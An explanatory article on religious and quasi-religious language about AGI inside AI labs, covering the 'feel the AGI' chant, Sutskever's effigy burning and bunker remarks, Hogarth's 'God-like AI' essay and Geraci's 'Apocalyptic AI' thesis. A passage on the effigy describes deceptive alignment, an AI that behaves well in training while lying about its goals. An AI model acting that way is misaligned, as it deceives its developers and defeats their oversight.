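# Religious language about AGI inside AI labs: "feel the AGI" and "God-like AI"

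## What AGI is and what makes language about it quasi-religious

Some people who build advanced artificial intelligence, and some people around them, describe it in religious language. The best-known examples are "feel the AGI", a chant that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever reportedly led among staff, and "God-like AI", the central phrase of a 2023 essay by the investor Ian Hogarth. This language is quasi-religious in that it resembles the words or rituals of a religion, but the people who use it do not present it as one.

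Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, but there is no agreed exact definition. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while the company's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has spoken of a system that could do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", a phrase quoted in a table of rival definitions in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls the term "frustratingly nebulous" and proposes measuring AI against the abilities of a well-educated adult. It divides those abilities into ten, including reasoning, memory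 and vision, each worth a tenth of the total score.

A machine can count as AGI under some of these definitions and not others. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several families of definition. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under those based on psychometric tests or on how efficiently a system learns new skills, and the economic definitions could not settle it without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, and the systems have improved a great deal since. Even so, two people who both say "AGI is near" may expect quite different things, and a person who chants the word may not have any particular definition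 in mind.

Superintelligence, a stronger notion than AGI, is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Alignment is the work of making an AI system act as its developers or users intend, and an "unaligned" system is one that does not. AI labs are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that develop the most capable models.

### OpenAI's founding mission

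OpenAI began as a nonprofit. Its founding announcement of 11 December (OpenAI, 2015) gave its goal as advancing AI in the way most likely to "benefit humanity as a whole", free of any need to make money. Sutskever was research director, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk were co-chairs. Backers committed $1 billion, though the group expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. AI systems were still narrow, but the founders wrote that in the extreme case AI might "reach human performance on virtually every intellectual task". They found it equally hard to imagine how much good and how much damage such AI could do. They wanted a leading research institution that would put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest to exist by the time AI reached that level.

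By 2018 OpenAI was using "AGI" where its founders had written "human-level AI". In its charter, it gave its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. It also wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", and promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI later took on a profit-making structure under the nonprofit but kept the mission sentence, which Altman (2026) repeated almost word for word in *Our principles*.

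This mission is meant to benefit everyone, and the staff are working toward an event as much as a product. Those features help explain why it would attract religious language, but they don't make it religious. The doctors who set out to eradicate smallpox also worked for all of humanity toward one future event. OpenAI's founders also wrote that the outcome of their venture was "uncertain", and religious creeds rarely express such doubt.

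### Vocabulary, practice and belief

Reports about the labs often conflate religious vocabulary, religious practice and religious belief. Religious vocabulary is wording, such as the metaphor "godlike". Religious practice is something people do, such as a chant or a ritual. Religious belief is a conviction that a person holds on faith and would keep regardless of the evidence. Any of the three can occur without the others.

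An engineer who reads a test result and tells a colleague that the new model is "godlike at debugging" is using a religious word, but she isn't taking part in a ritual, and she believes nothing about the model beyond what the test showed.

A group can have a ritual without religious vocabulary or belief. The staff of a small hosting company, for example, light a candle in front of their oldest server each time it lasts another year. The practice began as a joke, and nobody has wanted to be the one to stop it. They call it "server night", no one describes it in religious terms, and no one thinks the server notices.

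A researcher might be certain that AI will abolish death within his lifetime, plan his savings around it, and pick a later date whenever one passes. His belief works like faith, but if he never joins in a chant and talks only about chips and data, a reporter might spend a week with him without hearing any religious language.

Faith in this sense requires more than strong conviction. Someone who expects AGI within two years because of recent test results, but would drop that expectation if the results stopped improving, is making a forecast, even if it is a bad one.

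Occasionally all three occur together. Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer, founded a church called Way of the Future and registered it with the US tax authority. Epstein recounts in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* that Levandowski told the agency the church would pursue the "worship of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". He closed it in 2021 and announced a revival in 2023. Levandowski presented the church as a religion, so the term "quasi-religious" does not fit this case. Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, thinks that computing culture as a whole repeatedly reuses religious themes, but he grants that many people who imagine godlike machines may be doing so tongue in cheek.

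### Two ways to define religion

Scholars define religion in two standard ways. A substantive definition requires belief in a special kind of reality, such as gods or the supernatural. The anthropologist Edward Tylor gave the classic version in 1871, when he defined religion as "belief in spiritual beings". Later scholars widened it to include impersonal powers such as karma or the Dao, so that forms of Buddhism without a god would qualify. A functional definition is based on what a practice does for people. The sociologist Émile Durkheim said religion unites people into a moral community, and the theologian Paul Tillich said it organises a person's values. *The Concept of Religion*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that because these functions don't require a god, scholars have come to count nationalism, Marxism and even celebrity fandom as religions. A practice can also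 meet the substantive definition but not the functional one. A Thai villager who wears an amulet against forest spirits believes in the supernatural, but Durkheim would have called the amulet magic rather than religion.

Suppose the staff of an AI company are at a party and chant a slogan about the machine they hope to build. New hires pick it up, people who rarely meet shout it together, and some go home with a stronger sense that the work matters. On a loose reading, the chant passes the functional test because it has bound a group together and given some of its members a purpose, but it fails the substantive test because people can join in without believing in a god or a spirit. The philosopher Kevin Schilbrack limits religion to things that are neither empirical nor the product of anything empirical. An AI model is the product of chips, electricity and text, so it doesn't meet that standard,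 and even Levandowski's church would have trouble qualifying as a religion.

Passing the functional test shows less than it seems to, because Durkheim's definition in *The Elementary Forms of Religious Life* (1912) requires more than good feeling in a crowd. He defined a religion as "a unified system of beliefs and practices relative to sacred things", meaning things "set apart and forbidden", that joins all its adherents in one moral community, which he called a Church. Magic did not qualify, because a magician has "a clientele, not a Church", and the ties between magician and client are usually brief. One slogan at one party is not a system, and it sets nothing apart as forbidden. To meet the full definition, the chant would have to belong with other beliefs and practices, and the staff would have to treat something as sacred and form a lasting community around it. That could happen in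 a company, but showing it would take evidence about life there over months, not just a recording of the chant.

The loose test is also broad enough to include football songs and national anthems. If religion is whatever creates social cohesion, then every society will have religion, but only because of the definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Some scholars therefore require both elements. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz held that rituals with no reference to a metaphysical order are secular, however intense the feelings they arouse, so on his view the party chant is secular.

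Anthony Blasi, in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *Definition Of Religion*, credits functional definitions with "dodging the issue of the truth-value of beliefs". A sociologist who used such a definition to show that talk of AGI holds a company together would therefore have shown nothing about whether AGI is coming.

### What "apocalyptic" and "messianic" mean

"Apocalypse" is the Greek word for revelation. In *Apocalypse*, Collins, Yarbro Collins and colleagues (1979) surveyed the ancient texts called apocalypses and treated them as a literary genre in which an otherworldly being, usually an angel, reveals to a human a world beyond this one and a salvation still to come. No memo from an AI lab belongs to this genre, which Collins and colleagues distinguished from the outlook such texts express and from the social movements that hold that outlook.

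Applied to talk about AI, "apocalyptic" describes an outlook in which people expect a revelation or rupture to end the present order and open a transformed world, good or bad. *Revelation as an apocalypse* (van Niekerk and van Eck, 2025) summarises a fuller list of features that the biblical scholar Klaus Koch drew up in 1972, including that the end is close, that it involves the whole cosmos, and that its course was fixed long ago. Koch never intended a checklist, but it is useful to look for the belief in a fixed course. Someone who says that AGI may arrive within a few years, and that the result depends on what people do now, expects a rupture but does not think its outcome is fixed.

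"Messianic" means presenting a person, group or machine as the one that will bring salvation, while "apocalyptic" describes what is going to happen. A claim can be one without the other. A scientist who expects AI to kill everyone has an apocalyptic view, but it includes no savior. An executive is making a messianic claim if he promises that his company alone will rescue the sick, even if he expects the rest of life to go on much as before. The two often go together in religious tradition. Ruby Thelot, in Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse*, compares fears of superintelligence with the coming of Gog and Magog, which in Jewish thought is the final crisis before messianic redemption.

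### Geraci's "Apocalyptic AI"

The scholar of religion Robert Geraci made the fullest case that writing about AI follows an old religious pattern. In his book *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) argued that popular science authors, mainly the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose books appeared between 1988 and 2005, had borrowed from the apocalyptic traditions of Judaism and Christianity. In an earlier article of the same name, Geraci (2008) identified three elements of the pattern: alienation within the world, the desire for a heavenly new one, and purified bodies in which to live there. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) compared the ancient and modern versions in detail, as follows.

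| | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | Evil forces make good people suffer | Bodies make minds slow, forgetful and mortal |
| The rupture | God will soon defeat evil | Machine intelligence will soon race past ours (the "Singularity") |
| Why it is certain | God has planned it | Evolution and the exponential growth of computing lead there |
| The new world | A kingdom purified of evil | Cyberspace, and in the end a universe turned into a thinking computer |
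| The new body | A glorified, angelic body | A mind copied into a machine, where it lives for ever as software |

The match extends to the resurrection of the dead, whom Moravec and Kurzweil expected future minds to bring back as simulations. It leaves out God, whom nearly all these writers reject. Geraci later told the news agency AP (2025) that they "slide out God" and slide in cosmic laws that are supposed to play the same role. When the same reporter asked Kurzweil whether AI was his religion, he eventually said yes.

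The modern beliefs do resemble the ancient ones, at least in these books. Geraci's further claim, that the ancient beliefs led to the modern ones, is harder to establish. Collins and colleagues had warned, about the ancient texts they studied, that similarity does not imply a historical relationship, and people who fear death might well develop similar hopes independently. Geraci contrasts this with Japan, where Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals for the first industrial robots in factories and workers brought flowers. He attributes this welcome to a tradition that finds the sacred in made objects as well as in nature. The case fits the thesis that religious surroundings shape how people receive machines, but it is one comparison between places that differ in many other ways.

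Geraci's material also limits how far the thesis applies. The books he studied came out a decade or more before OpenAI existed, and they are mostly about leaving the body behind, which OpenAI's founding announcement and charter do not mention. One of the writers, the engineer Kevin Warwick, disagreed with the others and expected people to keep their bodies and add computers to their brains. Geraci also did not offer the parallel as a refutation. He thought these promises mattered because they shape public debate and funding, "whether or not they are plausible".

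Ancient apocalyptic writers meant to encourage their readers, though in everyday English "apocalyptic" suggests catastrophe. "In the ancient world, apocalyptic is not negative," Domenico Agostini, who studies this literature at the University of Naples L'Orientale, told AP. Collins and colleagues left purpose out of their definition because scholars often know too little about an ancient text's setting to be sure of its purpose. Others added it in the 1980s. Van Niekerk and van Eck quote one addition, which describes an apocalypse as "intended for a group in crisis", to exhort or console it. Persecuted readers learned from such a text that their suffering would end and that they should hold on. In that older sense, Kurzweil's cheerful forecast of immortality is more apocalyptic than a warning that AI will wipe out humanity.

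## "Feel the AGI": the chant, the effigy and the bunker at OpenAI

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Within days, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel published *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* in The Atlantic. The article mainly covered a dispute over how quickly to sell the company's products, but it also brought the chant to public attention.

Three employees told Hao and Warzel that Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, had begun to behave like a "spiritual leader". He constantly repeated the phrase "feel the AGI", and he led staff in chanting it at the company's 2022 holiday party, at the California Academy of Sciences in San Francisco. The phrase was popular enough that employees made a "Feel the AGI" emoji for Slack.

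The article also reported, citing "two people familiar with the event", that Sutskever commissioned a local artist to make a wooden effigy of an "unaligned" AI for a leadership retreat, and then set it on fire. Hao and Warzel wrote that he did this to symbolise OpenAI's commitment to its "founding principles". When Business Insider's *OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever once burned a wooden effigy* (2023) repeated the story, OpenAI had not yet answered the outlet's request for comment, sent outside US working hours.

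Hao and Warzel named none of these sources and did not specify how many people had described the party. The three employees vouched for the comparison of Sutskever to a spiritual leader, which is a judgment about his manner. A holiday party has many witnesses, so someone could easily have contradicted an invented chant. The effigy is harder to check because fewer people attend a leadership retreat, and someone "familiar with" an event may only have heard about it afterwards.

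### The retreat at Tenaya Lodge

Hao returned to the effigy in her book *Empire of AI* (2025), placing the burning at a September 2022 leadership retreat at Tenaya Lodge, a hotel near Yosemite National Park. In her account, Sutskever told colleagues that the figure represented an AGI that OpenAI had built and believed to be aligned, but then discovered was lying. He said OpenAI had a duty to destroy it.

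The article, unlike the book, dates the retreat to 2023. Both dates could be right if Sutskever burned an effigy at two retreats, as described in some accounts of the book. The date affects how to interpret the ceremony, because OpenAI had not released ChatGPT by September 2022. A burning that month can't have been a reaction to the product's success or to the commercial pressure that followed.

The article and the book also differ on what the effigy represented. The article called the AI "unaligned", while in the book it had seemed aligned until someone discovered it was deceptive. The book's version matches a problem that safety researchers call deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training because that serves some other goal. A deceptive AI is also unaligned, so the two versions are compatible. But the book's version makes the burning sound more like a safety drill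 than the religious ritual a reader of the article might picture.

The book is not an independent check on the article. The programmer Simon Willison noted in *20th November 2023* (2023) that the article already drew on Hao's research for the book. Some of the same people may have been her sources for both.

### The bunker and the "rapture"

In May 2025 The Atlantic published an adapted excerpt from the book, for which Hao had interviewed more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quotes it at length. The excerpt describes a meeting in the summer of 2023 between Sutskever and a group of new researchers. "Once we all get into the bunker," he began, and one researcher interrupted to ask what bunker he meant. "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," Sutskever replied. He reasoned that governments everywhere would want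 such a powerful technology, so the core scientists would need protection. He added that getting into the bunker would be "optional".

The dialogue comes from one researcher who was in the room. Two other sources told Hao that Sutskever often mentioned such a bunker, so the researcher probably did not mishear, but neither source confirmed the exact wording. The passage mentions no site, budget or builder. The remark about the bunker being optional may have been partly a joke.

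The same researcher told Hao that some people, Sutskever among them, "believe that building AGI will bring about a rapture", and added, "Literally, a rapture." This is one anonymous person's account of what others believed. Many evangelical Christians teach that in the rapture Christ will take believers up to heaven and leave everyone else behind. The researcher may have meant that these colleagues expected salvation for a chosen few, or may have used "literally" only for emphasis. The bunker resembles the rapture in that a select group is kept safe, but it was meant as a shelter from governments, which people taken up to heaven would not need.

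Hao told Big Think that she had interviewed more than 260 people for the book, but only one of them is the source for the word "rapture".

### How the story changed in the retelling

Most people probably know these episodes from shorter articles that retold Hao's reporting. They include *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025), *OpenAI's Top Scientist Wanted to "Build a Bunker Before We Release AGI"* (Al-Sibai) and a VICE article, which all covered the 2025 excerpt and each changed a detail.

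| Detail | Hao's account | Retelling |
|---|---|---|
| Who reported the bunker exchange | One researcher who was present | Several people who were present (Hetzner and Ivanova) |
| What two other sources confirmed | That Sutskever commonly mentioned a bunker | That he mentioned it in this exchange, which they had witnessed (Al-Sibai) |
| What the bunker was for | Protection from governments that wanted AGI | Shelter in case AGI caused the rapture (VICE) |

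The first two changes make the evidence look stronger than it is. The third merges Sutskever's remark with the researcher's comment about him, and gives Sutskever a religious motive in place of a political one. Al-Sibai also wrote that Sutskever believed some AI models were "slightly conscious", but Sutskever wrote on Twitter in 2022 only that they might be.

Accounts also differ on where the chant took place, with some putting it at a retreat or in team meetings. Hao and Warzel specified only the holiday party, but they called the phrase Sutskever's constant refrain, so he may have led the chant more than once.

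Very little of the religious vocabulary in these accounts is Sutskever's own. "Spiritual leader" came from Hao and Warzel's account of what employees told them, and "rapture" from the unnamed researcher. VICE added "Judgment Day", and Hetzner and Ivanova called AGI the "holy grail" of the field. Sutskever's own religious expressions are everyday idioms. A spokesperson told Perrigo, who profiled Sutskever for TIME, that he was in "what he describes as Monk Mode", which is slang for working without distractions. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*, he replied to a technical doubt by saying it showed a "lack of faith in deep learning". The chant and the burning are better evidence of quasi-religious practice than his choice of words.

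Hetzner and Ivanova asked OpenAI and Sutskever for comment and got no response, but they too had asked outside normal working hours. The lack of a response is therefore only weak evidence that the story is true.

### Speeches on tables

Joshua Achiam testified for OpenAI in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused the company of betraying its nonprofit mission. Achiam had joined in 2017 and was its chief futurist, a post he left in July 2026. According to Lopatto and Field's live coverage of the trial in The Verge, he recalled that in OpenAI's early days Sutskever would get up on tables to give impassioned speeches, usually about the science-fiction-like future that was approaching.

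Achiam gave this account under oath, and he had no obvious reason to invent it. It supports the employees' description of Sutskever as a kind of preacher, but it doesn't corroborate the reports of the chant, the effigy or the bunker. It also suggests that Sutskever spoke this way years before ChatGPT made OpenAI famous.

OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026) describes Achiam's work as "defining and evangelizing the mission". Technology companies have long called the people who promote their products "evangelists", so the word is probably weak evidence of anyone's beliefs.

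### Belief, theatre or a safety lesson

One reading is that Sutskever sincerely expected AGI to arrive soon and transform the world. Geoffrey Hinton, who supervised Sutskever's doctorate, told Hao that by 2023 Sutskever thought AGI was imminent, and an unnamed second source said the same. According to the excerpt, Sutskever had also begun spending half his time on AI safety, after years of working mostly on making AI more capable. That is better evidence of sincerity than a chant, because it took time away from work he had long cared about. People around him found him both more excited and more afraid.

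There is also evidence that his colleagues were sincere. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that in two years at the company he met people who were "dead serious about the mission", though he admitted that he had mostly dealt with staff who worried about safety. Hao, who is far more critical of OpenAI, has described interviewees whose voices shook when they talked about AGI. But when Big Think asked her whether the company's culture was cultish, she began by talking about Silicon Valley companies in general.

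Sutskever was probably sincere about the bunker. He apparently brought it up often, and in the one conversation on record he gave the practical reason that he expected governments to fight over AGI. But that reason is entirely political, and a person can believe it without expecting a rapture.

The chant and the effigy could also have been team-building theatre in the style of Burning Man, the festival in the Nevada desert where participants burn a giant wooden figure. The festival began in San Francisco and is popular with the region's technology workers, so those at the retreat would probably have recognised the reference. The company's staff also had a taste for mock ceremony. In 2018 Musk called Achiam a "jackass" in front of 50 or 60 people, and colleagues later gave Achiam a golden donkey trophy to commemorate it. The trophy appeared at the 2026 trial, as 智东西's *OpenAI再失一名元老* (2026)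 recounts.

Theatre is probably enough to explain the chant. People who joined in at an office party might have been expressing belief or affection for a colleague, or they might have been drunk. Theatre explains the effigy less fully. Burning Man gives its wooden figure no official meaning, but Sutskever told his colleagues what their effigy represented and what they had to do about it.

If the book's version is right, the burning was also a safety lesson. A company that discovered its AGI was deceptive would already have spent a fortune on it, and many people there would want to believe the fault was small or fixable. The executives at the retreat would have to decide whether to destroy it, and they would remember a burning effigy longer than a slide. So the effigy makes most sense as theatre with a lesson, which doesn't require anyone to have worshipped or feared the machine as a god.

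The Daily Beast's opinion piece *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI's Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* cited the effigy in arguing that the board removed Altman out of an ideological fear of AI, the way "perceived heretics" are driven out. Sutskever's conduct doesn't fit this account well. Within days of the firing, he expressed regret and signed a letter calling for the board to resign. He later testified in the Musk trial that he had compiled evidence of Altman's dishonesty at the board's request. He said Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI, according to a news report carried by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. His complaint was about how Altman treated people, but his expectations about AGI made it more urgent, since he had told board members that Altman should not have "the finger on the button".

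### What "feel the AGI" came to mean

The phrase remained in use after Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had led a safety team there with him, resigned the same week and told staff in his public farewell to "learn to feel the AGI" and to act with a seriousness suited to what they were building. Here the phrase meant taking AGI's consequences seriously before it exists. Leike was criticising the company, so the phrase already expressed more than enthusiasm for its products.

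Others use the phrase ironically. The newsletter writer Anatol Wegner brought up the chants to tease Sutskever about his later, more cautious forecasts. By February 2026 the phrase was familiar enough for The Atlantic to use it in a headline.

"It's very hard to feel the AGI," Sutskever said in the 2025 interview with Patel. He compared it to being young and talking about what it is like to be old and frail. A young person can try to imagine it, but then goes back to being young. He thought that most people who work on AI can't imagine its future power either, because the systems they use every day still make so many mistakes. He proposed releasing AI gradually so that people could see what it does. He said he had come to give this more weight over the previous year, and that it might change the plans of Safe Superintelligence (SSI), the company he co-founded after leaving OpenAI.

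### Sutskever's later forecasts

Patel also asked whether a superintelligence would be "godlike" compared with the rest of civilisation. Sutskever, without adopting the word, said it would be very powerful, that several such systems would probably appear at roughly the same time, and that it would help if their power could somehow be capped. He suggested that in the long run people might keep their place in such a world by joining their brains to AI, though he said he didn't like this idea. It resembles Kevin Warwick's hope of adding computers to the brain.

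He estimated that it would take "5 to 20" years, until between about 2030 and 2045, for an AI to learn as well as a person and then become superhuman. He expected the methods AI companies were using in 2025 to "go some distance and then peter out". Models did very well on difficult tests, he said, but when asked to fix a bug, they might introduce a second, then bring back the first while fixing that one. He concluded that models are far worse than people at generalising, or applying what they have learned to new situations, and that making them a hundred times larger would not transform everything.

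This is more restrained than the mood Hao described, but his position changed less than the difference in tone suggests. Fortune (2023) reported his view that superintelligence could arrive within ten years, by about 2033, which falls inside his later range. While still at OpenAI, he declined to give Patel a date for AGI because optimistic people working on a technology "tend to underestimate the time it takes". The sharpest contrast is between his cautious public statements and the private ones people described to Hao.

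Sutskever is still confident that AI will change everything. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life* covers a speech at the University of Toronto in which he said that "we all live in the most unusual time ever" because of AI, while granting that people often say such things about their own time. He still expects a rupture, but he has revised his view of how it will come about and gave evidence for the revision, as a forecaster would. The revision also suits his business, because a company with less money has more to gain if new ideas matter more than size. SSI had raised $3 billion by the time of the interview, and Patel cited estimates that OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone.

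## "God-like AI" and the promise of salvation in lab leaders' words

The phrase "God-like AI" reached a wide public through Ian Hogarth's essay *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, a warning about the labs that the Financial Times published in April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4. Hogarth had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups since 2014, including Anthropic, and he wrote the annual *State of AI* report with another investor, Nathan Benaich. He knew many of the people he was criticising, and he admitted that when he wrote "they" he really meant "we".

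### Hogarth's case against the race

The essay opens at a dinner party in February 2023, in an AI researcher's London penthouse. Hogarth asked an unnamed guest, a researcher who had made important contributions to the industry, how far away AGI was. "It's possible from now onwards," he replied. Hogarth asked whether he should warn people, and thought the researcher was struggling with the responsibility but carried along by the pace of progress. At home, Hogarth thought of his four-year-old and grew angry that a few private companies could make decisions affecting everyone on Earth without democratic oversight. He acknowledged that other estimates of AGI's arrival ranged from a decade to half a century or more.

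Hogarth thought that a "three-letter acronym" did not convey the scale of what AGI would be, so he called it "God-like AI". He defined this as "a superintelligent computer that learns and develops autonomously", understands its environment without supervision and can transform the world around it. "God-like" refers here to the system's power, not to anything supernatural. Hogarth wrote that no such system existed yet.

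The new name blurs the useful distinction between AGI and superintelligence. Hogarth relied on that distinction later in the essay, when he wrote that much of the debate depends on whether AGI will be God-like or "merely 'human level'". A reader who remembers only the definition could conclude that every lab working on AGI is trying to build something like a god.

He argued that the labs were making AI more powerful much faster than they were learning to control it. The computing power used to train the largest models had grown a hundred-million-fold in ten years. In 2012 one AGI start-up, DeepMind, had raised $23 million, and by 2023 at least eight organisations had raised a total of $20 billion. Yet in his research for the 2021 *State of AI* report, he had found fewer than 100 people working on alignment across the main labs, including about 2% of DeepMind's staff and 7% of OpenAI's. He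 compared the situation with the first atomic bomb test in 1945. Physicists had shown beforehand that the explosion was almost certain not to ignite the atmosphere, but nobody understood large language models well enough to offer a similar assurance.

Hogarth attributed the race partly to a desire for a place in history and partly to a sincere belief that success would be hugely good for humanity. He also thought each lab's leaders had persuaded themselves that everyone would be better off if their own organisation were in control. That belief is close to messianic, since it makes one group responsible for bringing a good future to everyone else.

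He had already signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In the essay he proposed regulating narrow AI like new drugs, and God-like AI like experiments that make viruses more dangerous, which governments restrict and have sometimes halted. He also described a thought experiment called "The Island", in which experts would work on God-like AI only inside a highly secure facility cut off from outside networks. All other attempts would be illegal, and no system could leave until it was provably safe. He wanted a plan to turn the labs into "a Cern-like organisation", modelled on the intergovernmental physics laboratory near Geneva. The comparison is imperfect because governments founded CERN to do basic physics, which no company was trying to sell, whereas an AI version would have to absorb businesses that already had billions of dollars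 from investors.

Hogarth also reported that the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, had dismissed dangerous God-like AI as "hype" that companies use to attract attention and capital. Gebru had told AI developers, "Don't attempt to build a God," and Hogarth thought many alignment researchers would agree.

The essay's religious language is strongest near the end. Hogarth's younger sister Rosemary, a doctor, was diagnosed with an aggressive brain tumour in 2012. Her family hoped that a new treatment would arrive in time, but she died in 2015. "I understand why people want to believe," Hogarth wrote. He called those who promise that a superhuman intelligence will solve cancer, climate change and poverty "evangelists". Longreads (2023) recommended the essay that April, calling his perspective "frank and unexpectedly personal".

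This passage describes the labs' hopes as a belief that meets a need, one Hogarth plainly felt himself. He did not call the belief false. He had written software to read cancer biopsies, so he had some reason to think that AI could help patients. He concluded only that the risks of going ahead without proper governance were too high.

In June 2023 the UK government made him chair of its new Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million in initial funding. That November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute, a public body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. It was much less than "The Island", because it could not stop a company from building anything. But it met one of the essay's demands, that experts outside the labs examine what the labs were making.

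### Describing, accusing and professing

When people in the industry use the word "god" about AI, they may be describing what a machine can do, accusing someone else of worship or hubris, or professing their own belief.

When Ke Jie, then the world's top Go player, lost to DeepMind's program in 2017, he described its capability by saying it had become "like a god of Go". Geoffrey Hinton made a broader claim when he told AP in August 2025, "It really is godlike." He had left Google two years earlier to speak about the dangers of AI, and he explained that he wanted to wake the public up so that they would put pressure on politicians. He was not recommending a new faith, and he told the same reporter that religion would be "in trouble" once people created other beings that could think for themselves, because humans would seem less special.

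Altman's phrase "magic intelligence in the sky" comes from a November 2023 interview with the Financial Times, *OpenAI chief seeks new Microsoft funds to build 'superintelligence'*. Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI earlier that year, and Altman hoped for more. According to Analytics Insight's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Reveals ChatGPT's Vision*, he said that tools such as ChatGPT were "channels" into a single product, the magic intelligence. The Decoder's *OpenAI's big goal is "magic intelligence in the sky"* treats the phrase as his name for AGI. Altman was explaining what his company sold, and he used the word "magic" rather than "god". "In the sky" may just be a joke about cloud computing, though it sounds like a description of heaven.

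Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, complained to the YouTuber Kallaway in June 2024 that some people in the industry talked about building one true AI "almost as if they think they're creating God or something". Rella (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg Sounds Off on Developing AI*, quotes him as adding, "that's just not what we're doing". He was promoting Meta's Llama models, which anyone could download, against rivals that kept theirs closed, though ITPro's *'I find it a pretty big turnoff'* notes that experts doubted Llama was fully open source. He risked little by making the comparison, since he had said that giving Llama away did not undercut Meta's revenue as it would for companies that sell access to their models (Fortune, 2025). By July 2025 he was promising "personal superintelligence" and saying that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly.

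Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, was harsher in AP's 2025 article, where he condemned "the pseudoreligious pursuit to try to build an alternative God". He called the heads of four big American AI companies "modern-day prophets" with four versions of the Gospel in The Independent's *How Silicon Valley is using religious language to talk about AI*, a collection of quotations that accompanied the article. He said they were all telling the same story, that AI is so dangerous "that I have to do it and nobody else". Zuckerberg had mocked his rivals for expecting too much of a single AI, whereas Tegmark, who helped organise the letter Hogarth signed, objects because he thinks the companies might succeed.

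Only Ray Kurzweil professed a belief of his own, when he eventually answered yes to a question from AP's reporter, and the word "religion" was the reporter's. Kurzweil explained that his expectations about technology shape how he thinks about "being here" and what he does with his time. He expects people to merge with AI and multiply their intelligence a millionfold by 2045. Tegmark said the scientific case for such ideas was "in no way stronger than the case for a religious afterlife". Kurzweil doesn't run an AI lab, so his answer is poor evidence of what lab leaders believe.

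### Musk on *God Coded*

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now develops rival models at SpaceX, is harder to classify. On 1 December 2026, IBTimes UK's *'To Optimus, We Are the Gods'* (2026) reported that he had compared people to gods and suggested that they might come to worship AI. The article drew on a preview of the first episode of *God Coded*, a Tablet magazine podcast released the same day. The John Templeton Foundation describes the podcast as an eight-part series in which technologists discuss how their views on faith and God affect their work, so Musk could hardly have avoided the subject.

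The host, Liel Leibovitz, asked Musk how anyone who doesn't believe that God made humans in his image could call human consciousness superior to an advanced AI. Musk answered that there was a "good chance" humans were created in the image of God. He then mentioned Optimus, the humanoid robot Tesla is building. Giatti's *Were humans created in God's image?* gives the fuller quotation: "So I guess, to Optimus, we are the gods." The headline left out "I guess", which made an aside about who designed whom sound like a boast.

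Musk's remark about worship also began with a question from the host. According to the condensed Chinese translation in 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), Leibovitz asked whether people were making an idol of AI, and Musk said that if they weren't yet, they would. He told an old joke in which scientists ask each new AI whether God exists, until a superintelligence replies that he does now. The science-fiction writer Fredric Brown published a version of the joke in 1954. Musk expected many people to see something divine in a mind far beyond their own, but he did not say that he would see it that way himself.

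He also revised one of his best-known stories. In April 2023 The Christian Post's *Elon Musk says Google co-founder wanted to build AI 'digital god'* (2023) reported his charge against Larry Page. On the podcast Musk said the idea of a digital god had never troubled him, although readers could easily take the charge as a complaint about blasphemy or hubris. He said he had worried about safety, and that Page had called him a "speciesist" for favouring humans over machines. Musk said this quarrel, at his birthday party, was the last straw before he decided to start OpenAI. This is Musk's side of a private argument, but if it is accurate, the religious phrase was a label for a disagreement about whether humans should survive.

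### Two essays about a better world

AI leaders can also promise something like salvation without mentioning a god. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two such essays, published by the heads of rival labs on their personal websites in autumn 2024.

In *The Intelligence Age*, dated 23 September, Altman wrote that within a couple of decades people would do things that "would have seemed like magic to our grandparents", and that "everyone's life can be better than anyone's life is now". He thought superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. The reason he gave for all this was that "deep learning worked".

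Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, followed in October with *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is about ten times as long and much more specific. The title comes from a 1967 poem by Richard Brautigan in which machines watch over people living among animals. Amodei described a future in which everything goes right with AI, including "the defeat of most diseases", a doubled human lifespan, and 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He also imagined a lasting victory for liberal democracy, which he called an "eternal 1991". People in his future keep their bodies, which stop getting ill, rather than uploading their minds as in the earlier writing Geraci studied.

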